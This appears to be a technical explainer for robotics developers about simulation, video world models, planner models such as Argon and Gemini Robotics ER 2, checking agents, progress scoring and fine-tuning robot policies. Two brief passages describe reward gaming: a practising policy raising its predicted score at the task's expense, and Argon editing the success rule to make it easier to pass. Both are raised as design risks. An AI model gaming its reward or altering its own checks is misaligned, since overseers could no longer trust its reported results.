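Google has also used a simulation to produce training data for a robot that handles many tasks. Antipov reports that Argon used one photograph of a work table to build a 3D simulation of it for robot arms. It then drew up 77 tasks and generated more than 4,500 simulated episodes across them.

After Google used this data, the real robot's success rate rose from 56% to 75%, and its average time per task fell from 35 to 24 seconds. If the average times include failed attempts and resetting takes no time, the robot went from about 58 successes an hour to about 112. The shorter times contributed somewhat more to this increase than the higher success rate.

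Antipov doesn't identify the policy or say how many real trials there were. The tabletop test may be part of the digital-twin training for Gemini Robotics 2.5 that 智东西 described, which would make the trained policy a VLA, but neither report links the two.

It's also unclear what controlled the arms in the simulated episodes. One common method is to write a program that reads every object's exact position from the simulator, information a real robot doesn't have. The program can then complete the tasks easily, while the simulator records what the cameras would have seen. A policy trained on the successful recordings learns to do the same tasks from the camera images.

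One photograph can be enough to build a simulation for training a policy, because the simulation doesn't have to match the table exactly. Argon can move the simulated objects, change their colours and vary the friction. A policy trained on thousands of these variations may learn general habits, such as lining up the gripper before closing it. A single throw at one particular board requires much more precise information about the scene.

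Google did not also train the same policy with the same amount of extra real data, so the improvement could come from the simulation or from more practice of any kind. It is also unclear whether the real tests used the 77 tasks from training or new ones. All the published results come from Google's own demonstrations and internal tests, and Antipov found no independent confirmation in October.

### Checking a simulation against the real world

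Other companies also build simulations from real scenes, often to test policies before running them on a robot. In *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026), World Labs, which makes AI models of 3D worlds, compares a simulation directly with reality. Two robot arms pack a box in both, using exactly the same sequence of movements. The company says the camera images, the motion of the objects and the outcomes matched closely.

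This is a demanding test because the arms run in an open loop, so a small difference between the two versions can grow with each movement. A developer can run the same test on the drawer by recording a real attempt, replaying its commands in MuJoCo and comparing the drawer's position throughout. However, World Labs chose its own example, and a match on box packing doesn't guarantee a match on pouring or folding.

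A developer who only wants to choose between policies can accept a less exact simulation. The usual measure is the correlation between simulated and real success rates, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. Suppose three policies succeed in 30%, 50% and 70% of real trials, and in 50%, 70% and 90% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct, even though the simulation overstates every success rate by 20 percentage points. So even when the correlation is high, a policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated trials may not be ready for a factory.

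Capturing realistic images also takes work. PolaRiS, a recent Real2Sim system, reconstructs real scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. The result can look almost like a photograph from any angle, but the blobs have no mass or friction. The video company Runway points out in *accelerating robot policy evaluation* that somebody has to scan the scene and set up the movable objects by hand.

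Runway's video world model, GWM-Robotics, needs only starting images, without a reconstruction, and generates up to 30 seconds of video in real time. Runway says the model outperforms PolaRiS and could be a practical substitute for testing on hardware, although it calls these results early. It also says Veo Robotics, a comparable model, can generate only 8 seconds at a time. The average task in Google's tabletop test took 24 seconds even after training, so an 8-second video would cut most attempts short.

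With a video model, a developer doesn't have to model soft or complicated objects by hand. But they can't change the drawer's friction from 1.5 to 2 newtons, or read off how hard the gripper is pulling. If the video shows the drawer opening, it may be hard to tell whether the real one would open or the model shows this only because it was trained on many videos of drawers. A MuJoCo simulation can be wrong too, but its assumptions are in a file that the developer can check.

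### Simulation or real data

Simulation is most useful when a robot needs a lot of practice. At 35 seconds each, 4,500 real episodes would take about 44 hours, plus the time to reset the table after each one. A simulator can run them overnight without wearing out the motors. It can also include accidents that are too risky to stage with a real robot, such as a fall down the stairs.

Simulations can run all day, every day, but they don't account for ageing hardware or a foot that slips on the floor, according to Semafor's *Apptronik turns robot simulations into reality*. Apptronik has opened a facility in Austin called Robot Park, where its robots practise in the real world. The company's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, told Semafor that testing there lets it "capture that physical nuance".

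Real data also works for objects that are hard to simulate. Cloth, food and tangled cables change shape in more ways than a simple model can describe, and getting their friction and stiffness right may take longer than collecting demonstrations. If a person steers a robot through folding a towel, the recording captures how the towel really behaves, and nobody has to model it.

Google Cloud rents out the computers that run simulations, and Apptronik makes the robots that collect real data, so both sides of this argument have a commercial interest. Google uses both methods. Apptronik says that data from Apollo 2 helps to improve the Gemini Robotics models, and Google DeepMind is Apptronik's research partner and an investor in the company.

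For a single task, collecting real demonstrations may well be quicker. Parada puts the number of examples needed to adapt Google's smallest VLA to a new two-armed robot at fewer than 200. At 35 seconds each, 200 examples would take about two hours of steering, not counting resets. Collecting that many for each of 77 tasks would take about 150 hours. A policy can reuse skills between tasks, so it would probably need fewer examples, but every new task still adds collection time, while one simulated table can serve for all of them.

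The drawer suits simulation because it is rigid, it moves in one direction, and three pulls are enough to work out its physics. The napkin weighs a few grams, its shape changes with every grasp, and a failed attempt does no damage, so a developer would do better to practise with it on the real arm. A developer can also combine the two methods, practising the drawer task in MuJoCo and using a few dozen real attempts to correct any errors from the simulation.

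## Running a long task with skills, tools and checking agents

Tidying a room can take dozens of movements, most of which depend on earlier ones. Developers can handle long tasks like this with an agentic workflow, in which a model divides the goal into steps, calls a tool such as a VLA for each step, checks the result and changes the plan if something has gone wrong.

*Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) gives the example of sorting rubbish into compost, recycling and trash. The robot's model has to look up the local rules online, recognise the objects and then have the robot move each one. The model can't write the full plan in advance because it doesn't yet know the rules.

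### Two cans and a pedal bin

Rao's prompt for Spot says that one soda can is behind the robot and another is on a black table to its left. It also names the bin and the skill to use. Going by the prompt and the video, the run looks roughly like this:

1. Spot finds a can and picks it up.
2. Argon looks at the wrist camera's picture, presumably to confirm that the gripper has the can.
3. Argon practises a three-legged stance in MuJoCo, using its digital twin of the bin.
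4. Argon checks in the front cameras that Spot's front-right foot will land in the middle of the pedal.
5. Spot presses the pedal and the lid opens.
6. Spot holds the can over the opening while two checking agents examine the foot and the hand.
7. Spot lets go of the can, then repeats the task with the other one.

The stance needs practice because a robot standing on three legs falls over unless its centre of mass stays above the triangle formed by its three planted feet. If Spot's weight is centred when it lifts its front-right foot, its centre of mass is on the edge of that triangle, so it has to lean back and to the left before lifting the foot.

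Reaching over the bin makes this harder. Suppose the whole robot weighs 40 kg, including an 8 kg arm. Moving the arm's centre of mass 30 cm forward moves the robot's by 8 × 30 ÷ 40 = 6 cm, so Spot has to lean back further. In simulation, Argon can find a workable posture without risking a fall by the real robot.

### What a skill contains

The skill supplies the details that Rao's short prompt leaves out. For coding agents, a skill is usually a folder with a text file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions for a type of task. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents.

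The agent normally starts with only the names and descriptions of its skills, and opens a skill's full file when a task requires it. A developer can therefore install dozens of skills without sending all their instructions with every request.

Rao doesn't show the contents of "spot-mobile-manipulation". A small skill of this kind might look like this invented example:

```
---
name: spot-mobile-manipulation
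description: Walk to objects, pick them up and
  put them down with Spot's arm.
---
1. On arrival, take a picture with the gripper camera.
2. Use the front cameras only for things near the floor.
3. To grasp, run pick_up.py with a point in the picture.
4. If it returns "hand full", put the object down first.
5. Before lifting a foot, run check_balance.py.
```

The first two instructions come from a problem Spot's engineers ran into. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a project in which an earlier planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, had Spot pick up shoes and soda cans in a home. Small changes in the wording of the tool descriptions made a noticeable difference. Descriptions as short as "take a picture" didn't produce the behaviour the engineers wanted, so they added that the gripper camera is the most informative one on arrival and that the front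 cameras are too low to show what is on a raised surface.

The engineers also had each tool return a sentence the model could act on, such as "I can't pick up something while my hand is full." Given an error code instead, the model might have tried the same grasp again.

ER 1.5 could only move Spot between places, take pictures, identify objects, grasp them and put them down. Boston Dynamics says these limits kept the robot's behaviour predictable. Argon can do more by writing new code, which is how it practised the pedal step, so a developer has to decide which of its programs may send commands to the robot.

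### Checking before the robot commits

In the prompt, Rao asks for checks before two actions that are hard to undo. A misplaced foot could tip the bin over or make Spot lose its balance, and a can that misses the bin may roll under a table.

The first check uses the front cameras, before Spot steps on the pedal. Before Spot releases the can, the prompt calls for a "2-agent verification swarm". The "foot-verifier" checks the foot on the pedal, and the "hand-verifier" checks in three dimensions whether the hand is lined up with the bin. Each agent is presumably a separate model session with its own question.

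The two questions need different views. Spot's front cameras are close to the floor, so they are well placed to see the pedal but can't look down into the bin as the wrist camera can.

The prompt has no instruction for what to do if a checker finds a problem. A developer could add that Spot may release the can only if both checkers approve, and that it should stop after three refusals. Asking the checkers for a measurement also helps, because Argon can correct the position if it is told "the hand is 4 cm too far left", but can only try something else if it is told "not aligned".

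At Argon's launch speed, a short reply takes about seven seconds, so Spot has to keep its balance for about seven seconds if the two checkers run at the same time, or about 14 if they run one after the other. Any reasoning tokens make the wait longer.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and one failed step ruins the task. These numbers are assumed, not measured. The chance of completing the whole task is:

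`0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%`

Now suppose the robot detects half of the failures and fixes them by trying again. The failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, so the result is:

`0.975¹⁰ ≈ 78%`

This assumes that every retry works. If retries also succeed only 95% of the time, the result is about 77%.

| Steps in the task | No checks | Half the failures detected and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% |
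| 20 | 36% | 60% |

With these checks, the robot can do a 20-step task about as reliably as a 10-step task without them.

The same arithmetic applies to published success rates. 智东西 reports that Apollo 2 succeeded 96% of the time in the Mercedes-Benz trial, but doesn't say how many attempts there were or whether a success meant one part or a whole tray. If it meant one part, a tray of ten would be completed without an error only about 66% of the time.

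### When a second checker helps

A second checker is most useful when it has evidence the first one lacks. Suppose two agents each miss 10% of badly placed feet. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same bad placement only 1% of the time. But if they run on the same model and look at the same picture, they may both misread the same shadow, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 10%.

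Calibration errors are worse. If the software draws the foot's target 3 cm from where the foot will land, every agent that looks at the drawing will approve the bad step.

The wording of the question also matters. If the planner writes "The foot is centred on the pedal, please confirm", the checker may simply agree. It is better to give the checker the picture without the planner's conclusion and ask where the foot is. A fresh session can help because it doesn't contain the planner's earlier reasoning.

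A physical check is often a better second opinion than another language model. Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a third-party guide for developers, advises against relying on a single visual judgement for any step with serious consequences. A standard soda can is about 6.6 cm wide, so if the gripper has closed completely, it isn't holding the can, even if the image suggests it is. For the pedal, the developer could check whether the lid has opened.

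### Using Gemini Robotics ER 2 as the planner

Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's specialised planner, leaves movement to a VLA or other software, so it doesn't need to write new movements for each task. Google had already split the work this way in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), which paired a planner, called the orchestrator, with a separate action model.

In the setup that Google's *Robotics with streaming* describes, the developer gives each tool a name and a list of its inputs, and writes the program that runs the tool on the robot and returns the result.

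For the soda cans, the developer might provide `navigate` for walking and `run_instruction` for the VLA. ER 2 could call `run_instruction` with "pick up the can on the black table", and the VLA would work out the arm movements. Google tells developers to mark physical actions as "blocking", so the model waits for each one to finish before choosing the next.

The streaming connection accepts at most one picture per second, and ER 2 doesn't respond to a picture unless text or sound comes with it. Google's sample program therefore sends a "heartbeat" every second, with the latest picture and a standing instruction. If the step is going well, ER 2 acknowledges this. If the step is complete, it issues the next instruction, and if the whole goal is complete, it ends the task.

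The heartbeat continues while the robot moves, so ER 2 can detect that an object is slipping before the movement ends. With Rao's arm harness, Argon gets a new picture only after the movement is over. But ER 2 can still miss fast events because it gets only one picture per second. A can falls from a 75 cm table in about 0.4 seconds, so one picture might show it on the table and the next might show it on the floor.

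A developer can also check a step using a recorded clip. Google's *Video understanding* includes a prompt for finding when a task was completed. In response, the standard version of ER 2 returns a time in seconds, or "null" if the task is unfinished. With another prompt, the model estimates progress in one of five brackets, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

### What Google measured

Google DeepMind published these results with ER 2 in July, before Argon came out. The first three rows test how well the model directs whatever is moving the robot.

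| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Best general model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing a person who steers the robot | 63.6% | 74.0% | Not listed |
| Directing a VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% | Not listed |
| Directing a VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% | Not listed |
| Detecting success in pictures | 82.9% | 87.7% | 83.6% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Detecting success in video | 76.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
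| Classifying progress | 42.7% | 57.4% | 46.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

ER 2 scored 14 points higher with a person moving the robot than with a real VLA. A person can fill in the missing details of a vague instruction or recover from a bad grasp without being told. But even with a person, ER 2 fell 26 points short of a perfect score. If the tasks were the same in both tests, a better VLA would make up only part of the shortfall.

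A failure report also shouldn't automatically trigger a retry, because the report may be wrong. Suppose ER 2's video score of 82.4% holds for both successful and failed steps, and the robot succeeds at 95% of its steps. In 1,000 steps, ER 2 would catch 41 of the 50 failures but would also report 167 successful steps as failures, so about four out of five of its failure reports would be false.

A second picture after an alarm takes little time, but repeating the step could do harm. For example, Spot might reach into the bin for a can it had already thrown away correctly.

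ER 2 scored well ahead of the other models on progress, but it still chose the wrong bracket more than 40% of the time. Random guessing would score about 20% if the brackets were equally common. A developer could use several readings to notice that a robot is stuck, but a single reading is too unreliable to decide that a step is finished.

Hansen and Xu report better results for moment finding, or identifying when an event happens in a video, such as a cup becoming full. ER 2 was 91.3% accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. A robot pouring 30 ml of coffee per second would pour about 29 ml in that time, which could overfill a small cup.

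The 0.96 seconds is not ER 2's response time. Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 runs four times as fast as much larger models with similar accuracy, and that its delay is less than a second. They don't give a measured response time for a complete robot task, so a developer should measure the time from a change in the scene to the robot's reaction.

The reasoning setting also affects this delay. Byrne and Xia found that ER 1.5 needed very little reasoning for simple jobs such as detecting an object, but did better on harder jobs when it reasoned more. A program could therefore allow more reasoning for the first plan and less for each heartbeat.

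### Coordinating several robots

ER 2 can also divide a task between robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* product page says robots can recognise each other's physical strengths and delegate work. In one demonstration, Apollo 2 works with a Franka F3 Duo, a two-armed robot. Hansen and Xu give no success rate for this teamwork.

In Google's sample code, sending a message is another tool. ER 2 writes the message and chooses a recipient, which can be the user or another robot such as "duo". The program then speaks the message aloud through separate speech software and delivers it to the recipient.

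Suppose Spot brings cans to a table, where a fixed arm sorts them. Agentpedia suggests keeping a list of what each robot can do and where it can reach, and having ordinary software reject any assignment that doesn't match the list. Spot could then assign the arm to take a can from the table, but not from the floor.

The handover needs its own check. If Spot reports that it has delivered a can but the can has rolled off the table, the arm may search for it indefinitely. It is safer for the arm to confirm that it can see the can before Spot leaves.

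### Argon or ER 2

Argon is the better choice when the robot can't yet do part of the task. It can write code, build a simulation and practise, as the pedal required. It also scored higher on ERQA than ER 2, which reached 78.5%, although Google reported the two scores separately.

ER 2 is a better fit when the robot already has a VLA or reliable functions for each step. It can follow the task while the robot moves, Google has tested it as an orchestrator, and it costs less per token than Argon. Google's comparison predates Argon, so it doesn't show whether ER 2 or Argon is better at planning.

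ER 2 is a relatively small model for a robot's "high-level brain". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) model card states that the model builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models. The streaming version lacks code execution, according to Google DeepMind's documentation. The standard version has it but doesn't support the live connection, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* page.

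A developer can combine the two. Argon could write and practise the pedal step in advance, and the developer could give it to ER 2 as a tool called `press_pedal`. ER 2 would run the task day to day, and the developer would need Argon again only if the bin changed or the step started to fail.

### How long tasks go wrong

The model may wrongly report that a can is in the bin just because it told Spot to let go. The cameras can't see inside the bin once the lid closes, so the program should require a picture of the can in the bin before Spot releases the pedal that holds the lid open.

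**Lost objects.** Rao's prompt describes the cans as "behind you" and "on your left", which is true only until Spot turns around. After Spot throws away the first can, the second is probably no longer on its left. Argon can avoid this by converting both directions to positions on a fixed map before Spot moves.

Long video streams cause a related problem because they can fill ER 2's context, which holds about 131,000 tokens. If each picture takes 258 tokens, as in Google's live streaming service, one picture per second fills that space in about eight and a half minutes, even without text. The program then has to drop or shorten older material. A short written list of each object, its last known position and whether the robot has dealt with it takes much less space.

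**Retries.** Google DeepMind reports that its VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, picked objects up from the floor in 45.7% of attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 84% of the time. But if a can is wedged against a wall, every attempt may fail for the same reason. After two failures, the robot should try something different, such as another angle, or ask a person for help.

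A lost connection can also make a robot repeat an action. If Spot steps forward but its reply never arrives, the program may send the command again, and Spot will step forward twice. Agentpedia recommends giving each command a unique number so that the robot's software can recognise a duplicate and return the earlier result.

**Delay.** If someone moves the bin while Argon is working out where to put Spot's foot, the command will be correct for the picture Argon received but wrong for the bin's new position. The program can record when it took the picture behind each command and reject the command if the picture is too old or the bin has moved since. For the pedal, the program should take a new picture just before Spot lifts its foot.

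## Labelling robot recordings, improving policies and steering a video model

A robot repeating a task all day records hours of video, most of it of little use for training until somebody describes what happens in it. Rao lists this labelling as a job for Argon, along with scoring how far each attempt got and using the results to improve the next one. Labelling can happen after the robot has stopped, so Argon's slow replies matter much less and a developer can use half-price batch requests.

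### Describing a recording after the fact

Training a VLA requires instructions as well as images and movements, but a recording may have no instruction, or only one for the whole task. In hindsight labelling, the model adds the missing text by splitting the finished recording into steps and describing each one, including how the gripper held the object, what went wrong and whether the step succeeded. Rao says the labelling can include a "detailed understanding of dexterity", which presumably means details such as where the fingers touch an object.

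For a 40-second recording of the mug and napkin task, the labels might look like this invented example:

| Time | Step | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 s | Stand the mug up | Success |
| 20–30 s | Pick up the napkin and carry it towards the mug | The gripper holds it by one corner |
| 30–32 s | Error | The napkin slips and lands on the table |
| 32–36 s | Pick up the napkin again | The gripper holds it near the middle |
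| 36–40 s | Put the napkin in the mug | Success |

The developer now has several short examples, each with its own instruction, instead of one long one, and can leave out the two seconds in which the napkin falls. The second grasp is worth keeping. Chef Robotics, which makes food-handling robots, points out that a policy that learns only from flawless demonstrations struggles as soon as something goes wrong.

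Labels can also make failed attempts useful. If a robot is told to put a mug on a plate but leaves it beside the plate, the recording is a good example of "put the mug beside the plate". In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do a simple version of this, naming the instruction a robot had carried out from the first and last pictures of a recording. They warn that training on relabelled recordings can fail to improve a policy. If a robot keeps missing to the left, for instance, its relabelled recordings will mostly teach it to put things on the left.

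Mistakes are often brief, so a labelling script has to send pictures frequently enough to catch them. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReSTEP, a set of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. The labels mark every stage of each task and every mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. In the bottle recordings, 400 mistakes cover 22,002 frames, an average of 1.8 seconds each at 30 frames per second. In the parcel recordings, the average is about 0.9 seconds, so a script that sends one picture per second could miss some mistakes.

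Developers should also give Argon both the wrist video and the wider view. In one simulated test by Ghasemipour and colleagues, a socket started to slip out of a robot's left gripper. The left wrist camera barely showed the slip, and the other cameras didn't show it at all.

### Turning labels into progress scores

The simplest value function, or running estimate of how close the robot is to success, rises evenly from 0% at the start to 100% at the end. It is easy to calculate, but it rises even when a napkin falls, because it depends only on elapsed time.

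ReSTEP's labels allow a better rule. Each stage gets a fixed share of the total, and the score rises evenly until the stage is complete. During a mistake, the score falls, but no faster than it was rising before. Afterwards it rises just fast enough to reach the stage's full score by the end of the stage.

The table applies this rule to the napkin recording, with half the score for standing the mug up and half for putting the napkin inside.

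| Part of the recording | Progress score | Change per second | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 s: the mug is set upright | 0% → 50% | +2.5 points | 1 |
| 20–30 s: first grasp | 50% → 75% | +2.5 points | 1 |
| 30–32 s: the napkin slips | 75% → 70% | −2.5 points | 0.14 |
| 32–40 s: second grasp and placement | 70% → 100% | +3.75 points | 1.65 |

Developers can use such scores to discard recordings that never get far, to detect when a task is complete, or to give some moments more influence in training than others. The last column uses a common formula for this, with 2.5 points per second as the normal speed:

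`weight = e^((change per second − 2.5) ÷ 2.5)`

The slip therefore counts about a seventh as much as an ordinary moment. The recovery counts 1.65 times as much as an ordinary moment because the rule makes the score catch up by the end of the stage, although the arm may not have moved any better than before. A developer could prevent this by capping the weight at 1.

The score can also keep rising during the action that causes a mistake. The gripper took hold of the napkin by one corner before the 30-second mark, while the score was still going up. With the weights alone, the policy would learn the bad grasp at full weight and ignore only the fall. The written label, "holds it by one corner", gives the developer a reason to remove the grasp as well.

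Even the simplest label, whether a run went cleanly, can be valuable. Chef Robotics added clean runs by its burger-making robot to the robot's training data, increasing the data by 4.5%. The company says the robot's success rate rose from 75% to 91.3%.

### How models score progress from video

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) found that showing a model the video in order and asking for a task-completion percentage at each frame works badly. The models tended to return steadily rising numbers, regardless of what the robot did.

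To solve this, the researchers shuffled the frames so that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model from 2024, had to examine the pictures instead of relying on their order. The model received 30 frames from each video and gave each one a percentage. The researchers also supplied the first frame as a fixed starting point, because many videos look just as plausible in reverse.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 1,000 recordings from 50 public datasets, and on 250 tasks with a two-armed robot, without training the model on any of them. They measured how well the order of the scores matched the real order of the frames, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (a perfect match). Most datasets had strongly positive results. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved the results further, even when the examples were videos of people.

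This measure suits only recordings in which everything goes well. At the five times that divide the napkin recording, a perfect scorer would get 0.9 because it would correctly give the napkin a lower score on the table than in the gripper, while a scorer that missed the slip would get 1. For the same reason, a low result from a reliable scorer can help developers find poor recordings.

Google's progress prompt for ER 2 would miss this slip for a different reason. The score drops from 75% to 70%, and both are in the 60–80% bracket. A developer who wants to weight training data should ask for percentages instead of brackets.

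By 2026, researchers had several other ways to get better scores. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible words instead of the answer it writes, which needs no extra training. To test this method, the researchers built a benchmark of 130 real tasks, some on YAM arms. RoboDopamine learned from more than 3,400 hours of robot data and still needs demonstrations to adapt to a new task. According to *ProcVLM* (2026), Robometer also learns from comparisons between recordings.

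Moments that look alike are harder to score. An empty gripper above a table could mean that the robot hasn't picked up the bottle yet or that it has already put it away. A model that can't distinguish 10% progress from 90% may output 50%, which is wrong in both cases. REMORA, the scoring model that Wang and colleagues trained on ReSTEP, keeps a memory of earlier frames and selects the likely score closest to its previous one. It was more accurate than SARM, an earlier progress model, on both ReSTEP tasks.

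Shuffling makes this problem worse because it removes the order that would distinguish the two moments. A developer could try both versions with Argon and compare the results with 20 recordings scored by hand. If each picture takes 1,120 tokens and Argon uses 2,000 reasoning tokens, scoring 30 frames costs about 9 cents as a batch request. Scoring 1,000 recordings this way would cost about $87.

### Robots that practise with predicted scores

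Ghasemipour and colleagues let robots learn from their own progress scores. They started with a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it on recordings of people steering robots. The model learned to copy the movements and to predict how many time steps remained before the robot reached its goal.

The robots then practised, with this reward for each movement:

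`reward = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after`

If a push reduces the prediction from 30 steps to 28, the reward is 2. If the robot then loses the block and the prediction rises to 45, the reward is −17. An attempt counted as a success when the prediction came close to zero. A frozen copy of the model did the scoring, so training the policy couldn't change how it was scored.

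In the main test on real hardware, robot arms pushed coloured blocks around a table, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". Three or four arms practised for about 20 hours. One person watched all of them and reset a table if a block fell off or five minutes had passed since the last shuffle. The model determined when an attempt counted as successful.

| Task | Before practice | After practice | Amount of practice |
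|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks, real robots | 62–63% | 87–88% | About 20 hours |
| Pushing blocks, simulation | 45% | 75% | 10% more robot time |
| Pushing blocks in simulation after training on real robots | 22% | 59% | 3% more attempts |
| Pushing a banana, real robots | 63% | 85% | About 8 hours on two robots |

More demonstrations helped much less than practice did. In simulation, eight times as many demonstrations raised the success rate from 45% to only 60%. On the real robots, four times as many made no difference, according to the project page for *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*. Practice added 15% more attempts according to the page, but about 3% according to the paper. The 3% seems to be relative to the full set of demonstrations, and the 15% to the fifth of that set that the robots started with.

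The banana was a harder test because the training data contained no bananas and because a banana spins if the robot pushes it in the wrong place. After practice, the robots pushed it at the middle or the tips, which kept it from spinning.

This method depends on camera images that show whether the task succeeded. In a simulated task with a peg and a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully inserted, so the researchers added a reward bonus for full insertion. A real robot might need a sensor for this. Success rates could also fall if practice continued too long. The researchers suspect that the policy was then improving its predicted score at the expense of the task. Testing the policy separately at regular intervals would show when to stop.

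General knowledge made the scoring much better. When the researchers replaced the scoring model with one whose vision and language parts had been trained separately, the robots improved less. In simulation, the original scorer produced better policies with 20% of the demonstrations than the replacement did with 80%. This is a good reason to try a general model such as Argon as a scorer, although the researchers used a much smaller model and trained it on robot data first.

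### Improving a movement on the real robot

Rao also lists "iterative self-improvement on hardware" among Argon's uses. The robot runs a movement, Argon inspects the result and changes the code or a number in it, and the robot tries again. Argon made the final adjustments to Apollo's cornhole throw this way, shifting the release point after watching where each bag landed.

The improvement is stored in the robot's code rather than in Argon, so a developer can read it, copy it to another robot or undo it. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead changed the policy network, which is harder to inspect but can learn skills that nobody could adjust with a few numbers. Unlike the cornhole throw, for example, folding a towel has no single obvious number to correct.

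Somebody also has to reset the scene. Rao's `home` command leaves the mug upright with the napkin inside. A person can remove the napkin and lay the mug down again, or the developer can write a second program to make the arm do it. 何 doesn't say who brought the bags back to Apollo.

The developer should decide what counts as success before the first run. In cornhole, a run succeeds if the bag goes into the hole. For the mug, the rule might be that five seconds after the gripper lets go, the mug is upright and the whole napkin is inside it. Argon can apply this rule to the pictures, but it shouldn't be able to edit the program that contains the rule, because it could then improve the results by making the rule easier to satisfy.

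An apparent improvement can also be due to luck. Suppose Argon tries eight versions of a movement ten times each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. There is a 77% chance that at least one version will succeed eight or more times. The developer should therefore run the winning version again and judge it only by the new attempts.

### Spelling "ARGON" in generated video

The Scrabble example replaces the robot with Gemini Omni. Google announced Omni in May 2026 as a model that generates video from text, pictures, sound and other video (Thompson, 2026, *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action*). Rao's video begins with the tiles G, R, A, N and O scattered in front of a pair of robot hands.

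Rao's prompt sets rules for the instructions that Argon writes after checking each piece of video. Each movement must have a start time, be simple and go in one direction. An idle hand should stay back, and neither hand should block the view of the tiles, so that Argon can check the result. Argon must also list which parts of the table become empty when a tile moves, which probably stops Omni from showing a second copy of the tile in its old place.

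The 33 steps average between six and seven per tile. The example shows that Argon can keep track of a goal over many steps, detect changes in a picture and correct its instructions.

But Argon only writes sentences, and Omni fills in the finger movements, so the finished video contains no joint angles, gripper positions or forces that a developer could send to a robot. If a sentence says that the fingertips push a tile to the left, Omni can show the tile sliding in a straight line, but a real tile may turn, as the banana did. If a piece of video goes wrong, the program can generate another one, but it can't undo a physical mistake such as knocking a tile off the table.

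It's also hard to say how well Omni predicts physical events, because Google published no benchmark results when it launched the model (RCTV, *Gemini Omni Shipped a Distribution Move*, 2026).

### Testing a policy in a video model

A video model such as Runway's GWM-Robotics can test a robot policy only if it responds to the policy's own movement commands and shows what would happen, including the failures, which are the difficult part. Suppose policy A succeeds in 60% of real attempts and fails because objects slip, while policy B succeeds in 70% and fails because the gripper misses. If the video model wrongly shows success in 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misses, A will score 92% and B 73%, so a developer who trusts the video will choose the worse policy. Slips are a plausible weak point for the model because they depend on friction and grip force.

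Missing sensor data is another limit. The newsletter article *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips* discusses a driving simulator that generates radar signals as well as camera images. It argues that a simulator with only camera images can't validate a system that also uses radar, and that the same applies to touch and sound in robot manipulation. For example, a video wouldn't supply the holding and contact signals that Rao's harness uses.

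Using a world model for practice is less risky, as long as the final test is on a real robot. Ghasemipour and colleagues mention later work that applied their practice method inside simulators built on video models. The research group OpenDriveLab (2026) reports gains of 35% to 45% on real tasks that need skilled hand movements, after using world models to improve a policy. The real tasks would probably have exposed anything false the robot had learned from the model.

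A developer who still wants to compare policies with a video model should start with a few whose real success rates are known. If the model ranks those incorrectly, the developer has little reason to trust its ranking of new ones.

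## Choosing between prompting Argon and fine-tuning a robot policy

Simulated practice, labels and progress scores are mostly ways to improve a trained policy, so a developer first has to decide whether the task needs one. A developer who prompts Argon builds the harness around it, as with the mug and napkin, and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning requires demonstrations and produces a network that moves the robot directly.

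### How a fine-tuned policy is made

Developers usually start with a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA) rather than train a robot policy from scratch. The VLA has already learned from recordings of many robots and usually builds on a general vision-language model. It can already recognise a toolbox and follow a short instruction, so the new examples mainly have to teach it how a particular robot closes that toolbox's lid.

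Google reserves its VLAs for partners and testers, so many developers will start with an open model. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, lets anyone download π0.5, the VLA that *CaP-X* tested. Its lightest fine-tuning method trains a small set of added weights and fits on one high-end gaming graphics card.

Next, a person steers the robot through the task, often by moving a second arm that the robot copies. Software records camera images, joint angles and gripper position dozens of times a second, along with an instruction such as "close the toolbox".

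In training, the network receives the pictures from one recorded moment and predicts the movements that followed. The simplest method adjusts the network to make this sum smaller:

`error = Σ (predicted joint position − recorded joint position)²`

The sum covers every joint over a short stretch of movement. Two hundred 35-second demonstrations, recorded at 50 moments per second, contain 350,000 moments, which helps explain why a few hundred demonstrations can be enough.

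If half the demonstrations pass a mug on the left and half on the right, the prediction that minimizes this error is the average of the two, which runs straight into the mug. Many VLAs, including π0.5, avoid this by starting from random numbers and refining them into one plausible movement that passes the mug on one side.

Small mistakes can also build up. If the gripper drifts 2 cm off course, it may reach a position that no demonstration covered, where the network's next prediction is likely to be worse. Developers therefore include demonstrations in which the arm starts out of position and recovers.

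Finally, the developer installs the network on a computer in or near the robot and keeps the cameras where they were during recording. Google supplies tools for some of this work. Alongside its first On-Device model, Google DeepMind (2025) released a software kit that let testers try the model in MuJoCo and adapt it to their own tasks.

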